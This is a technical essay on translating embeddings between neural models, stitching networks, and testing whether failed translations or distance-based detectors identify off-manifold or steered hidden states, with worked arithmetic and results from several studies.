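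The poor scores of the Procrustes fit are weak evidence about whether a global rotation exists, because 15 seed pairs can determine a rotation in at most 15 dimensions and these spaces have hundreds or thousands. Between Mistral and OpenAI on SciFact, the fit's F1 score rose from 8.9% with 15 seed pairs to 16.8% with 20 and 40.1% with 30, while the linking method stayed at about 85%. A fairer test would fit the rotation to the thousands of links that the linking method recovers, then check on other documents whether the rotation's errors grow with distance.

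## The view that fidelity reflects the test more than the models

A translation score depends on the translator, the choice of models and the pool of candidate texts, as well as on the models' geometry. A sceptic can therefore accept every result so far and still doubt that the models have much in common. A flexible map between two closely related models might score well anyway if the test texts are easy to tell apart.

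### Fitting pairs that have no relation

As noted earlier, a linear map on $d$ dimensions can fit any pairing of up to $d$ linearly independent vectors exactly. Let the source vectors be the $n\le d$ columns of $X$ and their partners the columns of $Y$. Because the columns of $X$ are independent, $X^\top X$ is invertible, and the map

$$L = Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

satisfies $LX = Y$. The argument requires nothing of $Y$, so the same formula fits a shuffled pairing just as well.

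With more than $d$ pairs the fit is no longer exact, but it can still look good. If the vectors are centred, a linear map fitted by least squares to shuffled pairs explains on average a share $d/(n-1)$ of the targets' variance. In 768 dimensions that is 77% for 1,000 pairs, 7.7% for 10,000 and less than 0.1% for a million. A rotation has less freedom because it must preserve every angle. But after centring, unrelated texts are almost at right angles in both spaces. With a few dozen pairs, even a shuffled pairing therefore roughly preserves the angles, and some rotation will nearly fit it.

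This objection does not apply to scores on held-out texts, because a map fitted to shuffled pairs does no better than guessing on a new text. vec2vec and mini-vec2vec also had no true pairs to memorize, so their accuracy must come from some regularity that connects the two sets of vectors.

That regularity may not extend beyond the kind of text used for training. Jha and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and also tested on tweets and medical records. For models with different pretrained networks, top-1 accuracy among 800 tweets was at least 0.94 in 11 of 14 directions, and the other three involved E5. Among 8,192 medical records, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 and was below 0.3 in 11 directions. If a single rotation related the two spaces everywhere and the translator had learned it, accuracy shouldn't depend on how much a text resembles the training data. So either the spaces match less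 well for medical text, the translator learned the relation only for text like its training data, or medical records are harder to tell apart.

### Models with a common ancestor

GTE, E5 and Stella were all fine-tuned from BERT, and six of the 20 translation directions in vec2vec's main results are between these models. In all six, matching the vectors without translating them already gives a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.99. Fine-tuning apparently changed the coordinates too little for one text's vector to be mistaken for another's, so accurate retrieval between these models is not evidence that separately trained networks converge.

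The results in the other 14 directions counter this objection. In those directions, the identity map finds essentially no correct matches while vec2vec succeeds, and the models share no pretrained weights that could explain its success.

The models may still share training data. Jha and colleagues describe them as having different training data but do not measure the overlap. BERT was trained partly on English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the passages in Natural Questions. Large web crawls contain much of the same material. Developers also tend to fine-tune embedding models on the same few public question-and-answer datasets.

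If two models have similar spaces because they were trained on the same texts, the similarity is still real, and the translation scores that detect it are not an artefact. Overlapping data would instead weaken the Platonic explanation, that models converge because they describe the same world. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train pairs of models on corpora whose known overlap ranges from none to complete, and measure how translation accuracy changes. The monolingual language models of Zhou and colleagues come fairly close to the case of no overlap, although corpora in two languages can still cover the same events.

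### The number of candidates

Retrieval gets harder as the pool grows. Suppose that each wrong candidate lies closer to the translation than the right one does with probability $p = 0.00001$, independently of the others. With $N$ candidates,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = (1-p)^{N-1}.$$

This gives 92% for 8,192 candidates, 37% for 100,000 and 0.005% for a million. So a translator that looks nearly perfect in the usual test could be useless for searching a large database.

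Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because some texts are much easier to find than others. Suppose instead that $p$ is 0.0000001 for 90% of texts and 0.0002 for the other 10%. Accuracy among 8,192 candidates is again 92%, but among a million it is still 81%. We can't tell these cases apart from accuracy at a single pool size.

Mean rank is more informative here. Whether or not the candidates are independent, it equals $1 + (N-1)\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability that a wrong candidate beats the right one. If all texts were equally hard, vec2vec's accuracy of 0.84 from GTR to E5 would imply a mean rank of about 1.17. The reported mean rank is 2.88, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of texts. In a pool of a million similar passages, the mean rank would rise to about 230. Dar's linear translator between the same two models had a mean rank of 1.06, which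 would rise to only about 8.

### What happened when the pool grew

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the effect of pool size on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions of Huh and colleagues as queries, but let the models look for neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama 3B, the share of common neighbours was:

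| Neighbours compared | Pool of 1,024 | Pool of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The score stayed about the same when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the pool instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Two models may pick the same neighbour in a small pool only because it contains nothing closer. In a large pool, the vision model may find a car photographed in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match. The remaining agreement is thousands of times the chance level, so the models share coarse categories.

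More detailed captions, of about 500 words, raised the scores but didn't prevent the drop. Huh and colleagues had reported that stronger language models agree better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend also disappeared when they compared the nearest ten neighbours in a pool of a million, but returned when they compared the nearest 1%. This complicates the Aristotelian view as well. The "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration was based on ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1% of the pool, so it was rather coarse.

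For two models of the same modality, however, agreement stayed about the same as the pool grew. OpenLlama 3B and OpenLlama 13B had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of texts at every pool size up to a million, so a larger pool doesn't by itself make the measure collapse. These two models belong to one family and probably agree more than most, but models from different families also agreed closely in another test. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models the same captions of ImageNet photographs and correlated the models' rankings of distances between captions within a category. The correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. Language models therefore seem to share fine structure with each other that they don't share with vision models.

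None of these experiments involved fitting a translator, so they don't establish how well vec2vec would perform among a million candidates. But they show that we shouldn't assume the steep decline between images and text would also occur between two text models.

### How similar the candidates are

A larger pool is harder mainly because it contains texts that are closer to the right one. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let all vectors have length 1, and suppose that the translation has cosine $c$ with the right vector $y$ and an error in a random direction:

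$$t = c\,y + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e.$$

The right candidate then has a similarity of $c$ to the translation. A wrong candidate whose cosine with $y$ is $s$ has an average similarity of $cs$, plus noise from the error. In $D$ dimensions, the right candidate's lead in standard deviations of that noise is

$$z = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\,\sqrt{D-1}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{1+s}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, which is close to the lower end of Dar's results, the chance that one wrong candidate wins is:

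| Cosine between wrong and right candidate | 768 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 34% |

Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the last column may be more realistic. Real errors may also be worse than random ones, since a translator could lose the details that distinguish similar texts. Even so, the table shows why a mediocre translation can be enough to identify the right passage among thousands, since most of the others are about something else.

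Medical records may be a naturally harder candidate pool, since many of them resemble each other. A cleaner test would use near-paraphrases of each text as candidates, such as the same sentence with a negation, a different date or another person's name. If the translator still found the right one, the two models' embeddings would have to share much finer distinctions than the standard test requires.

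Practical search also asks for more than finding a text's own vector. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) deals with companies that replace their embedding model but don't want to re-embed a whole database, and maps each query from the new model's space into the old one. *ERA* (2026) states the requirement for such a map $g$ between a source model $f_S$ and a target model $f_T$. For every query $q$ and document $d$,

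$$g(f_S(q))\cdot f_T(d) \approx f_T(q)\cdot f_T(d),$$

so that the translated query ranks the documents as the target model's own query would. In the simple model above, take two documents whose cosines with the query are 0.62 and 0.60, and 0.6 with each other. A translated query with $c=0.5$ in 768 dimensions puts them in the right order only about 64% of the time, although the same translation would almost never confuse the query with an unrelated text. Preserving rankings over a whole collection is therefore better evidence of shared geometry than top-1 accuracy is.

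### Matching texts without their meaning

A translator needs 13 bits of information to pick one text out of 8,192, and not all of those bits have to concern meaning. An embedding may also record the text's length, how common its words are, its punctuation and whether it is a question. If two models record these properties in similar ways, a translator can use them to match texts.

Such cues would still be part of both models' geometry, so a good score would still reflect something the models share. But the objection weakens the claim that they share a representation of meaning. It also applies to the high correlations among the language models that read ImageNet captions, because captions that differ in content also differ in wording.

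Jha and colleagues ran one test in which surface cues should help little. They translated tweet embeddings and compared each one with the target model's embeddings of 19 topic names. Between models with different pretrained networks, the nearest topic was correct for 24% to 37% of tweets. The figure was 24% to 34% when one model embedded both tweets and topics, so translation preserved the broad topic about as well as it could. Translation did much worse on medical records. A correct disease description was among the nearest ten of 2,673 for 9% to 36% of translated records, compared with 76% to 100% when one model embedded everything. Translation between these models evidently preserves some meaning but loses much of the detail in unfamiliar material.

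Doshi and colleagues used two artificial languages with different symbols, and every sentence was 16 symbols long, so neither vocabulary nor length could explain why separately trained models agreed on neighbours. For real text, a researcher could choose candidates of the same length with equally common words, or predict both models' vectors from such surface features and fit the translator only to the part those features don't predict.

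### Stitching as a test of similarity

The tests so far have compared translated vectors with target vectors. Model stitching instead tests whether a second network can use the translated vectors. It passes the output of one trained network's early layers through a small added layer, the stitch, and into another trained network's later layers. Both networks stay frozen while the stitch is trained.

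Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a test of similarity. If $r$ is the first part of one network, $A_{>\ell}$ the part of network $A$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{S}$ a family of simple maps, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

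where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a task such as classifying images. A penalty near zero means that $r$ can replace the first $\ell$ layers of $A$ almost without loss.

Bansal and colleagues used the stitching penalty to decide between two hypotheses about training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks have roughly the same ones. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched with at most about 3% additional error, and classifiers trained with and without labels with at most about 5%. CKA similarity varied widely for the same kinds of networks. Bansal and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage of stitching, because a stitch can discard coordinates irrelevant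 to the task, while CKA counts them.

They also considered whether the stitch might learn the task by itself. To limit this, they used only simple, mostly linear maps. As a control, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. This shows that a stitch can't make up for a network that has learned nothing, but it doesn't show that two networks must have learned the same thing to be stitched successfully.

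*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error after stitching two models, based on how well their kernels align. Well-aligned models should therefore stitch well, but the bound does not imply that models that stitch well are aligned.

### Stitches that produce unusual states

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to train a stitch. Direct matching brings the stitched states as close as possible to the receiving network's own states, as a paired translator does. Task loss matching adjusts the stitch until the final output is good, without regard to those states. Researchers who use stitching as a similarity test normally choose task loss matching.

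Doubts about it arose when Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found unexpectedly high accuracy for stitches between layers that should have little in common. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then ran a basic check. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself, and between two networks of the same design, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and counted how often each measure picked the right layer:

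| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task loss matching often rated some other layer as more similar to a layer than the layer itself. This happened although training started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test. (Between two transformers, direct matching was also barely better than guessing, so it is not a reliable measure there either.)

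Next they tested whether the receiving network normally produces states like the stitched ones. For each layer they trained a detector to tell states caused by ordinary CIFAR-10 images from states caused by unrelated images, then applied it to the stitched states. After task loss matching, the detector could in most cases separate stitched from normal states almost completely, even when the stitched network classified very well. The exceptions were mainly early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. After direct matching, the stitched states looked normal whenever accuracy was high.

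A simple map can do this. Suppose the receiving network labels a state "cat" if its first coordinate is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and its normal states lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A stitch that outputs (50, 0) for every cat and (−50, 0) for every dog achieves perfect accuracy with states that the network never produces. Training on the task does not discourage these states, because the network labels them correctly even though they lie far from its normal ones.

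So task-trained stitches between these image classifiers often succeed through abnormal states. However, a detector can completely separate two sets of states that differ only slightly but consistently, so its success doesn't show how far apart they are. The experiments also don't cover language models.

### Stitching networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that they knew relied on different information. They first used images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour. The early layers of a network trained to recognize only the colours could replace those of a network trained to recognize only the shapes, with no loss of accuracy at any layer tested.

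Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits. They trained the stitch on plain coloured squares and fed its output into a network trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Then they replaced the first network with random noise, clustered around one arbitrary point for each class. This also worked for digits. In a network trained on ImageNet, noise gave an accuracy below 5% at the two earliest positions, but 97% at the next and 100% after that, above the network's normal 76%.

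Smith and colleagues think that these stitches succeed largely because the vectors form well-separated clusters. When they spread the noise more widely around each centre, accuracy fell. Clusters are enough because, to classify ten digits, a linear map only has to send ten cluster centres to ten suitable places. In a space of more than ten dimensions, it can do this for any pairing of centres and classes. Testing on held-out images doesn't rule this out, since each image falls into one of the same ten clusters. They also stitched a network back into itself and trained the stitch to label every digit as the next one. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

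Text retrieval is harder for such a map because a linear map in 768 dimensions can't place thousands of unseen passages individually. Matching them requires a relation between the two spaces that extends beyond a few clusters. The noise experiments also trained and tested the stitch on a task other than the receiving network's own, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. Not every stitch worked. A network trained to ignore texture reached at most 49% when stitched into the standard ImageNet network.

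A task-trained stitch measures something narrower than similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that training the stitch with the usual classification loss amounts to estimating how much usable information about the task the second representation has beyond the first. Even colours and noise clusters can contain all the information needed to predict the labels.

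The critics disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure after task loss matching as evidence that two representations differ, because the method is so permissive. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have failed to find a good map, as happened in the search for translators between English word spaces.

Direct matching penalizes errors even in directions that the receiving network ignores. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls task-trained stitches too forgiving and direct matching too strict. It proposes training the stitch so that the receiving network's later layers, through the second-to-last, behave as they normally do. It also attributes the results of Smith and colleagues to a neglect of invariances, the input changes that a network ignores. When the digit changes but its background does not,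 a colour network's answer stays the same while a shape network's answer changes. Images in which colour and shape always agree cannot reveal this difference.

vec2vec and the Procrustes fit aim at the target model's own vectors and do not train on a later task, so the evidence against task-trained stitches doesn't apply to their scores directly.

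## Whether a failed translation shows an off-manifold representation

A stitch between two networks can succeed even though it produces abnormal states. Failure alone doesn't show that a vector is abnormal, because ordinary vectors also fail to translate, and in some tests nearly all of them do. But if a translator handles ordinary vectors well, a vector it fails on is probably abnormal, and that warning would help anyone who edits or monitors a model's hidden states.

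### When no correct translation exists

Top-1 accuracy and cosine similarity both compare a translated vector with the target model's own vector for the same text. An edited hidden state has no such vector to compare against. If a researcher adds a steering vector to one of model A's states, there may be no text that produces the result, and so no correct translation in model B's space. The researcher has to define failure another way.

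The target could be model B's state for the unedited text. The translation will then miss the target by roughly as much as the edit moved the state, whether or not the edited state is still normal. Suppose a researcher replaces the state for "She lives in Paris" with the same model's state for "She lives in Rome". Both states are ordinary, but the translation of the Rome state may be far from B's state for the Paris sentence.

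We can also check whether the translated vector lies near B's ordinary vectors, as Mikolov and colleagues did with their cut-off for Spanish words. But a translator can turn ordinary inputs into abnormal outputs. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) fitted a translator between the hidden states of two Pythia language models after normalizing them. The fit was stable, but the translated states had an average length of about 0.85, while the receiving model's own states averaged about 68.70. A check on length would have rejected all the translated states. Rescaling them corrects the problem, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

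A round trip to model B's space and back needs no target vector, but for some translators it detects nothing.

### Five causes and their tests

A vector can fail to translate for at least five reasons, and only one of them concerns where the vector lies in its own space.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The translator did not train properly | Score it on new texts of the kind used for training, and repeat the training from other random starts | Familiar texts fail too, or scores differ widely between runs |
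| The text is unlike the training data | Score other ordinary texts of the same kind, then refit with some of them included | They fail too, and refitting helps |
| The target model lacks the information | Give the target model pairs of texts that differ only in the relevant detail | Its vectors for the two texts hardly differ |
| The shared latent space is too small | Run a self round trip, then widen the latent space | The loss occurs without a second model and shrinks as the space grows |
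| The source vector is off-manifold | Apply a detector in the source space, and translate the unedited vector as well | The detector flags the vector, and the unedited version translates well |

The last test is convincing only after the researcher has ruled out the other causes, because an unusual text can also trigger a detector. For example, the embedding of a medical record may lie far from every vector in a reference bank built from Wikipedia.

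### Translators that did not train

Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs for each translator. To measure how often a run succeeds, they separately trained 15 translators between two models built on the same pretrained network and 15 between models built on different ones. Each run had a different random start and made ten passes through the data. When the models shared a pretrained network, 14 runs reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 80% and the other reached 72%. When they did not, only 3 runs reached 80%.

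If each run between unrelated models has a 20% chance of success, five runs in a row will all fail about a third of the time, and a researcher needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. A single failed attempt to train a translator between such models is therefore almost no evidence about the vectors. The 20% rate is itself imprecise when estimated from fifteen runs, and the true rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 48%.

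Choosing the best run makes sense when testing whether any good translator exists. But how strongly a failed translation suggests an off-manifold representation depends on how often the translator in use fails on ordinary vectors, and that translator may perform much worse than the published best run.

Word vectors show the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues found that the unpaired search failed completely between English word spaces that a Procrustes fit on known pairs could align almost perfectly. Søgaard and colleagues reported in 2018 that unpaired word translation also failed between distant languages. Those languages' spaces may be less similar, and a fit on known pairs can show how much this contributes to the failure. If the paired map works, the search was at fault, and if it also fails, the spaces probably differ, but the words themselves are not unusual in either case.

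### Ordinary text that the translator has not seen

Most of vec2vec's translators did much worse on medical records than on text like their training data. The table gives top-1 accuracy for two of the source models:

| Target | From GTR, familiar text | From GTR, medical records | From GTE, familiar text | From GTE, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Stella | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
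| GTE | 0.93 | 0.12 | – | – |
| GTR | – | – | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| E5 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

All the figures for medical records from GTR use the same 8,192 source vectors. Translation into Granite's space matched about half of them to their counterparts, while translation into E5's space matched only 1%. Whether a vector is off-manifold in GTR's space can't depend on the target model, so the difference must come from the translators or the target models. Likewise, translating GTE's vectors for the same records succeeded every time with Stella and failed nine times in ten with Granite.

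A researcher who suspects that a vector is off-manifold can translate it into several unrelated models. If only one translation fails, the source vector is probably not the cause. Failure in all of them is better evidence that the vector is off-manifold, though unfamiliar text could also cause that.

GTE and E5 evidently distinguish the records, and in compatible ways, so the failed translation between them can't be explained by the records being too similar. Their vectors can be compared without translation, and untranslated GTE vectors matched the right E5 vector for 98% of the records. After translation, only 54% did, so the translator lost information that was available to it, even though the mean cosine rose from 0.69 to 0.86. Accuracy also fell from 98% to 60% when translating from E5 to GTE, and from 86% to 46% from E5 to Stella.

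The check works only for models with a common ancestor. Between GTR and E5, untranslated vectors match no better than chance on any text, so the similarity of the records may still explain part of the failed translation. The translator did preserve some coarse information, since its mean rank was 1,414, against about 4,096 for random guessing. Retraining it on medical records would show how much of the loss comes from the training texts.

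### Targets that seem to lack the information

CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its vectors may leave out much of what an encyclopedia passage contains. Jha and colleagues translated passages between CLIP and their five text models, with these top-1 accuracies among 8,192 candidates:

| Text model | Into CLIP | Out of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
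| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Despite the result for GTE, CLIP does have something in common with text models. Its vectors contain enough information to find 61% of the passages in Stella's space, and translation between Stella and GTE has an accuracy of 1.00. Translating from GTE to Stella and then to CLIP would probably find many of the matches that the direct translator missed, although the errors of the two steps would add up. Jha and colleagues train both directions of a pair together, and both directions failed for GTE and for E5. The most likely explanation is that these two translators did not train properly.

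Missing information may still account for some of the lower scores. Translation from CLIP into Granite, Stella and GTR was about twice as accurate as translation from those models into CLIP. This would happen if many encyclopedia passages had similar CLIP embeddings, so that even a good translation into CLIP's space was often closest to the wrong passage.

A researcher can measure how much of a failure is due to the target model by giving that model the same task without the translator. Jha and colleagues used their Granite-to-CLIP translator to search 5,000 photographs by caption. The right photograph was among the nearest 16 for 23% of the translated captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself and about 0.3% for random guessing. Even a perfect translation would therefore have failed for a quarter of the captions, although all of them were ordinary descriptions of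 photographs.

### Shared spaces that are too small

In Chanda and Madiraju's pathology study, 53% of translations to another encoder failed, as did 19% of self round trips, which involve no other encoder. If every image patch that fails the self round trip also fails between encoders, the bottleneck accounts for about 36% of the failures between encoders.

The rest depended strongly on the direction of translation. All the vectors came from ordinary tissue slides, so treating each failure as a sign of an off-manifold vector would have flagged more than half of a normal sample.

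Some of what a translation loses may be real content that only one model represents. Chanda and Madiraju compared five encoders at three magnifications and found that their average linear CKA fell from 0.609 at the lowest to 0.553 at the highest. The encoders' representations were more similar for the coarse organization of tissue than for the details of cells. The shared space gave mixed results in predicting mutations from the images. For the gene GATA3 in breast cancer, it improved on the best single encoder, raising the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) from about 0.55 to 0.63. For TP53 in lung and colon cancer, it did worse than the alternatives. A plausible reason is that the evidence for some mutations lies in features that the encoders don't share. A vector rich in such features would translate badly even if it lay on its own encoder's manifold.

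### What a round trip can detect

If the translator is orthogonal, translating a vector from A to B and back can't show whether it is off-manifold, because every vector returns unchanged, even noise. Measuring distances after translation doesn't help either, because a rotation preserves the distance between a vector and A's ordinary states. A rotation can add information only if the researcher compares its output with B's own vectors, but every difference between the two models also affects that comparison.

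If a researcher fits separate linear maps in each direction, an ordinary vector can come back from the round trip with a larger error than one far outside the normal range. Suppose model A's vectors have two coordinates. Model B also has the first coordinate, but nothing in B is related to the second. The best linear map to B keeps the first coordinate and discards the second, and the best map back can't restore it. The ordinary vector (1, 2) therefore returns as (1, 0), with a squared error of 4, while (50, 0), which is far outside the normal range, returns unchanged.

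The same holds in general. Take centred vectors with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$, and let $\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{yx}^\top$ be the covariance between the two spaces. With plenty of data, the least-squares maps are $F = \Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$ and $G = \Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}$, so the round trip is

$$GF = \Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}.$$

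The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares $\rho_k^2$ of the canonical correlations, which measure how well the best-matched directions of the two spaces predict each other. A component with $\rho_k = 1$ returns unchanged, however large it is. One with $\rho_k = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its size, and one with $\rho_k = 0.5$ keeps 25%. The round trip therefore flags vectors with large components in directions that the models don't linearly share, whether those components come from an edit or from legitimate content that only model A represents.

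The error is also proportional to the size of the centred vector. An intervention that shrinks a state towards the mean therefore shrinks the state's round-trip error too, which makes the state look more normal.

An informal proposal uses the same measurement to study models rather than to detect abnormal vectors. It subtracts the loss of the self round trip from the loss of the full one:

$$\|F_{B\to A}(F_{A\to B}(x)) - x\|^2 - \|R_A(x) - x\|^2.$$

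A large difference is not enough to identify a concept that model A understands and model B lacks. Subtracting the self round trip removes most of the loss from a narrow latent space, but the difference can also be large because the text is unfamiliar to the translator or because the vector is abnormal. A researcher therefore can't use the same number as evidence for both a missing concept and an off-manifold vector. For example, the translator from GTE to E5 lost much of the detail in medical records. Under the proposal, a researcher might conclude that E5 lacks medical concepts, but the untranslated vectors matched 98% of the time, so E5 does distinguish the records.

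The researcher needs more vectors to choose between the two interpretations. If the vectors for many unedited texts on one topic lose about the same component in translation, the cause is probably something that model B or the translator handles differently. If a state loses little in translation before an edit and much more after it, the edit caused the loss, but it may only have moved the state towards ordinary content that B doesn't share.

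Nonlinear translators have no such formulas. vec2vec trains its translators to produce realistic vectors in the target space, using only inputs within the range of ordinary text. Such a translator might turn an abnormal vector into an equally abnormal one, or into a normal-looking vector for unrelated text. In the second case, checking the output would not reveal the problem.

A round trip through text is more promising. SONAR encodes a sentence as a single vector and can decode a vector back into a sentence. If $D$ is the decoder and $E$ the encoder, $E(D(x))$ is always the vector of a sentence. The error $\|E(D(x))-x\|$ must therefore be large when $x$ is far from every sentence vector, which isn't true of an orthogonal round trip. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2026) uses the consistency between successive encoding and decoding to build an anomaly detector,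 which it describes as accurate. It also reports that certain dimensions of the embedding are sensitive to perturbation and indicate when decoding goes wrong. The detector targets decoding errors, a broader category than off-manifold vectors, because a decoder can also garble the vector of an ordinary but difficult sentence. The method also involves only one model, so it doesn't depend on what two models share.

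### How many failures would be off-manifold

Even a translator that rarely fails on ordinary vectors will produce mostly false alarms if off-manifold vectors are rare. Suppose that 1% of vectors are off-manifold, and that translation fails for 90% of these and for 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 vectors, 100 are off-manifold and 90 of them fail. Of the 9,900 ordinary vectors, 495 fail. The share of failures that come from off-manifold vectors is

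$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%.$$

A failure has raised the probability from 1% to 15%, which may justify a closer look but not the conclusion that the vector is abnormal. The result depends heavily on how often ordinary vectors fail. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed and takes some failure rates from published translators, counting a translation as failed if its nearest candidate is wrong:

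| Ordinary vectors that fail | Example | Failures that are off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | – | 50% |
| 2% | Dar's linear map, GTR to E5 | 31% |
| 5% | – | 15% |
| 16% | vec2vec, GTR to E5 | 5% |
| 99% | vec2vec, GTR to E5, medical records | 0.9% |

In the last row, a failure makes it slightly less likely that the vector is off-manifold, because ordinary records fail more often than the 90% assumed for off-manifold vectors. The 90% figure is arbitrary, but the example shows why researchers have to measure the ordinary failure rate on the same kind of text.

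Laboratory tests can hide this problem. In an experiment with equal numbers of steered and unsteered states, about 95% of the same translator's failures would come from steered states. In a stream of mostly unsteered states, about 15% would.

### Detecting abnormal vectors directly

Several methods, including the nearest-neighbour score in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, examine a vector in its own space, without a second model. This score uses Euclidean distance by default, with cosine distance as an alternative for high-dimensional spaces. The cosine version ignores length, so it would not detect a state that points in a normal direction but is 80 times too short.

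Distance between embeddings can also be a poor guide to abnormality. Embeddings can crowd around a common direction, a property called anisotropy. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi argue that such geometric properties can hinder detectors that rely on distance, so they process the embeddings to reduce anisotropy before looking for anomalies.

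The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the vectors vary in each direction:

$$d_M(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ordinary vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Suppose that two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in the usual sense. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4 and 160, because the second breaks the pattern. *Genesis Steering* (2026) lists earlier work that applied this distance to text encoders and language models to find unusual inputs. The method amounts to assuming that points at the same Mahalanobis distance are equally common, which real hidden states satisfy only roughly.

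Both kinds of detector usually look for vectors that are too far away. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, found a case in which abnormal states are too close. They steered the hidden states of ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, to make it generate more soluble proteins. As the steering grew stronger, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while a second model's confidence that the sequences would fold into a stable structure fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In one extreme case, ESM-2 generated a chain of a single repeated amino acid, and the solubility predictor scored it 0.99.

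Zhang and colleagues scored each sequence by a simplified squared Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations between coordinates:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{1280}\left(\frac{h_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2.$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of the hidden state at position $i$, $L$ is the number of positions, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate for natural proteins. The average score was 1,226 without steering and fell to about 640 under strong steering, close to the 604 for random strings of amino acids. The states had collapsed towards the mean, even though the steering method rescaled every state to its original norm.

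A nearest-neighbour detector might miss such a collapse. If ordinary states vary independently in 1,280 coordinates with variance 1, two of them are typically about 50.6 apart, but each is only about 35.8 from the mean. A state at the mean would therefore be closer to its neighbours than ordinary states are to theirs, even though the model almost never produces a state there. Real states have more structure, so the effect is probably smaller. A linear round trip would have the same problem, because its error shrinks along with the state.

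Zhang and colleagues turned their score into a filter that rejects any sequence scoring below 1,229. At one moderate steering strength, the filter kept 16% of the sequences steered for solubility, and these had an average folding confidence of 0.647, compared with 0.401 for the whole group. But it also rejected half of the unsteered sequences, so it was only 1.7 times as likely to reject a steered sequence as an unsteered one. This matters little in protein design, where a researcher can generate more candidates. But if a monitor had these rejection rates and 1% of states were steered, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

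The filter also failed at even stronger steering. At the highest strength tested for heat stability, the average score was 1,398 and nearly every sequence passed the filter, but folding confidence was only 0.470, compared with 0.578 without steering. An upper limit on the score would not have helped much, because scores for unsteered proteins have a standard deviation of 317.

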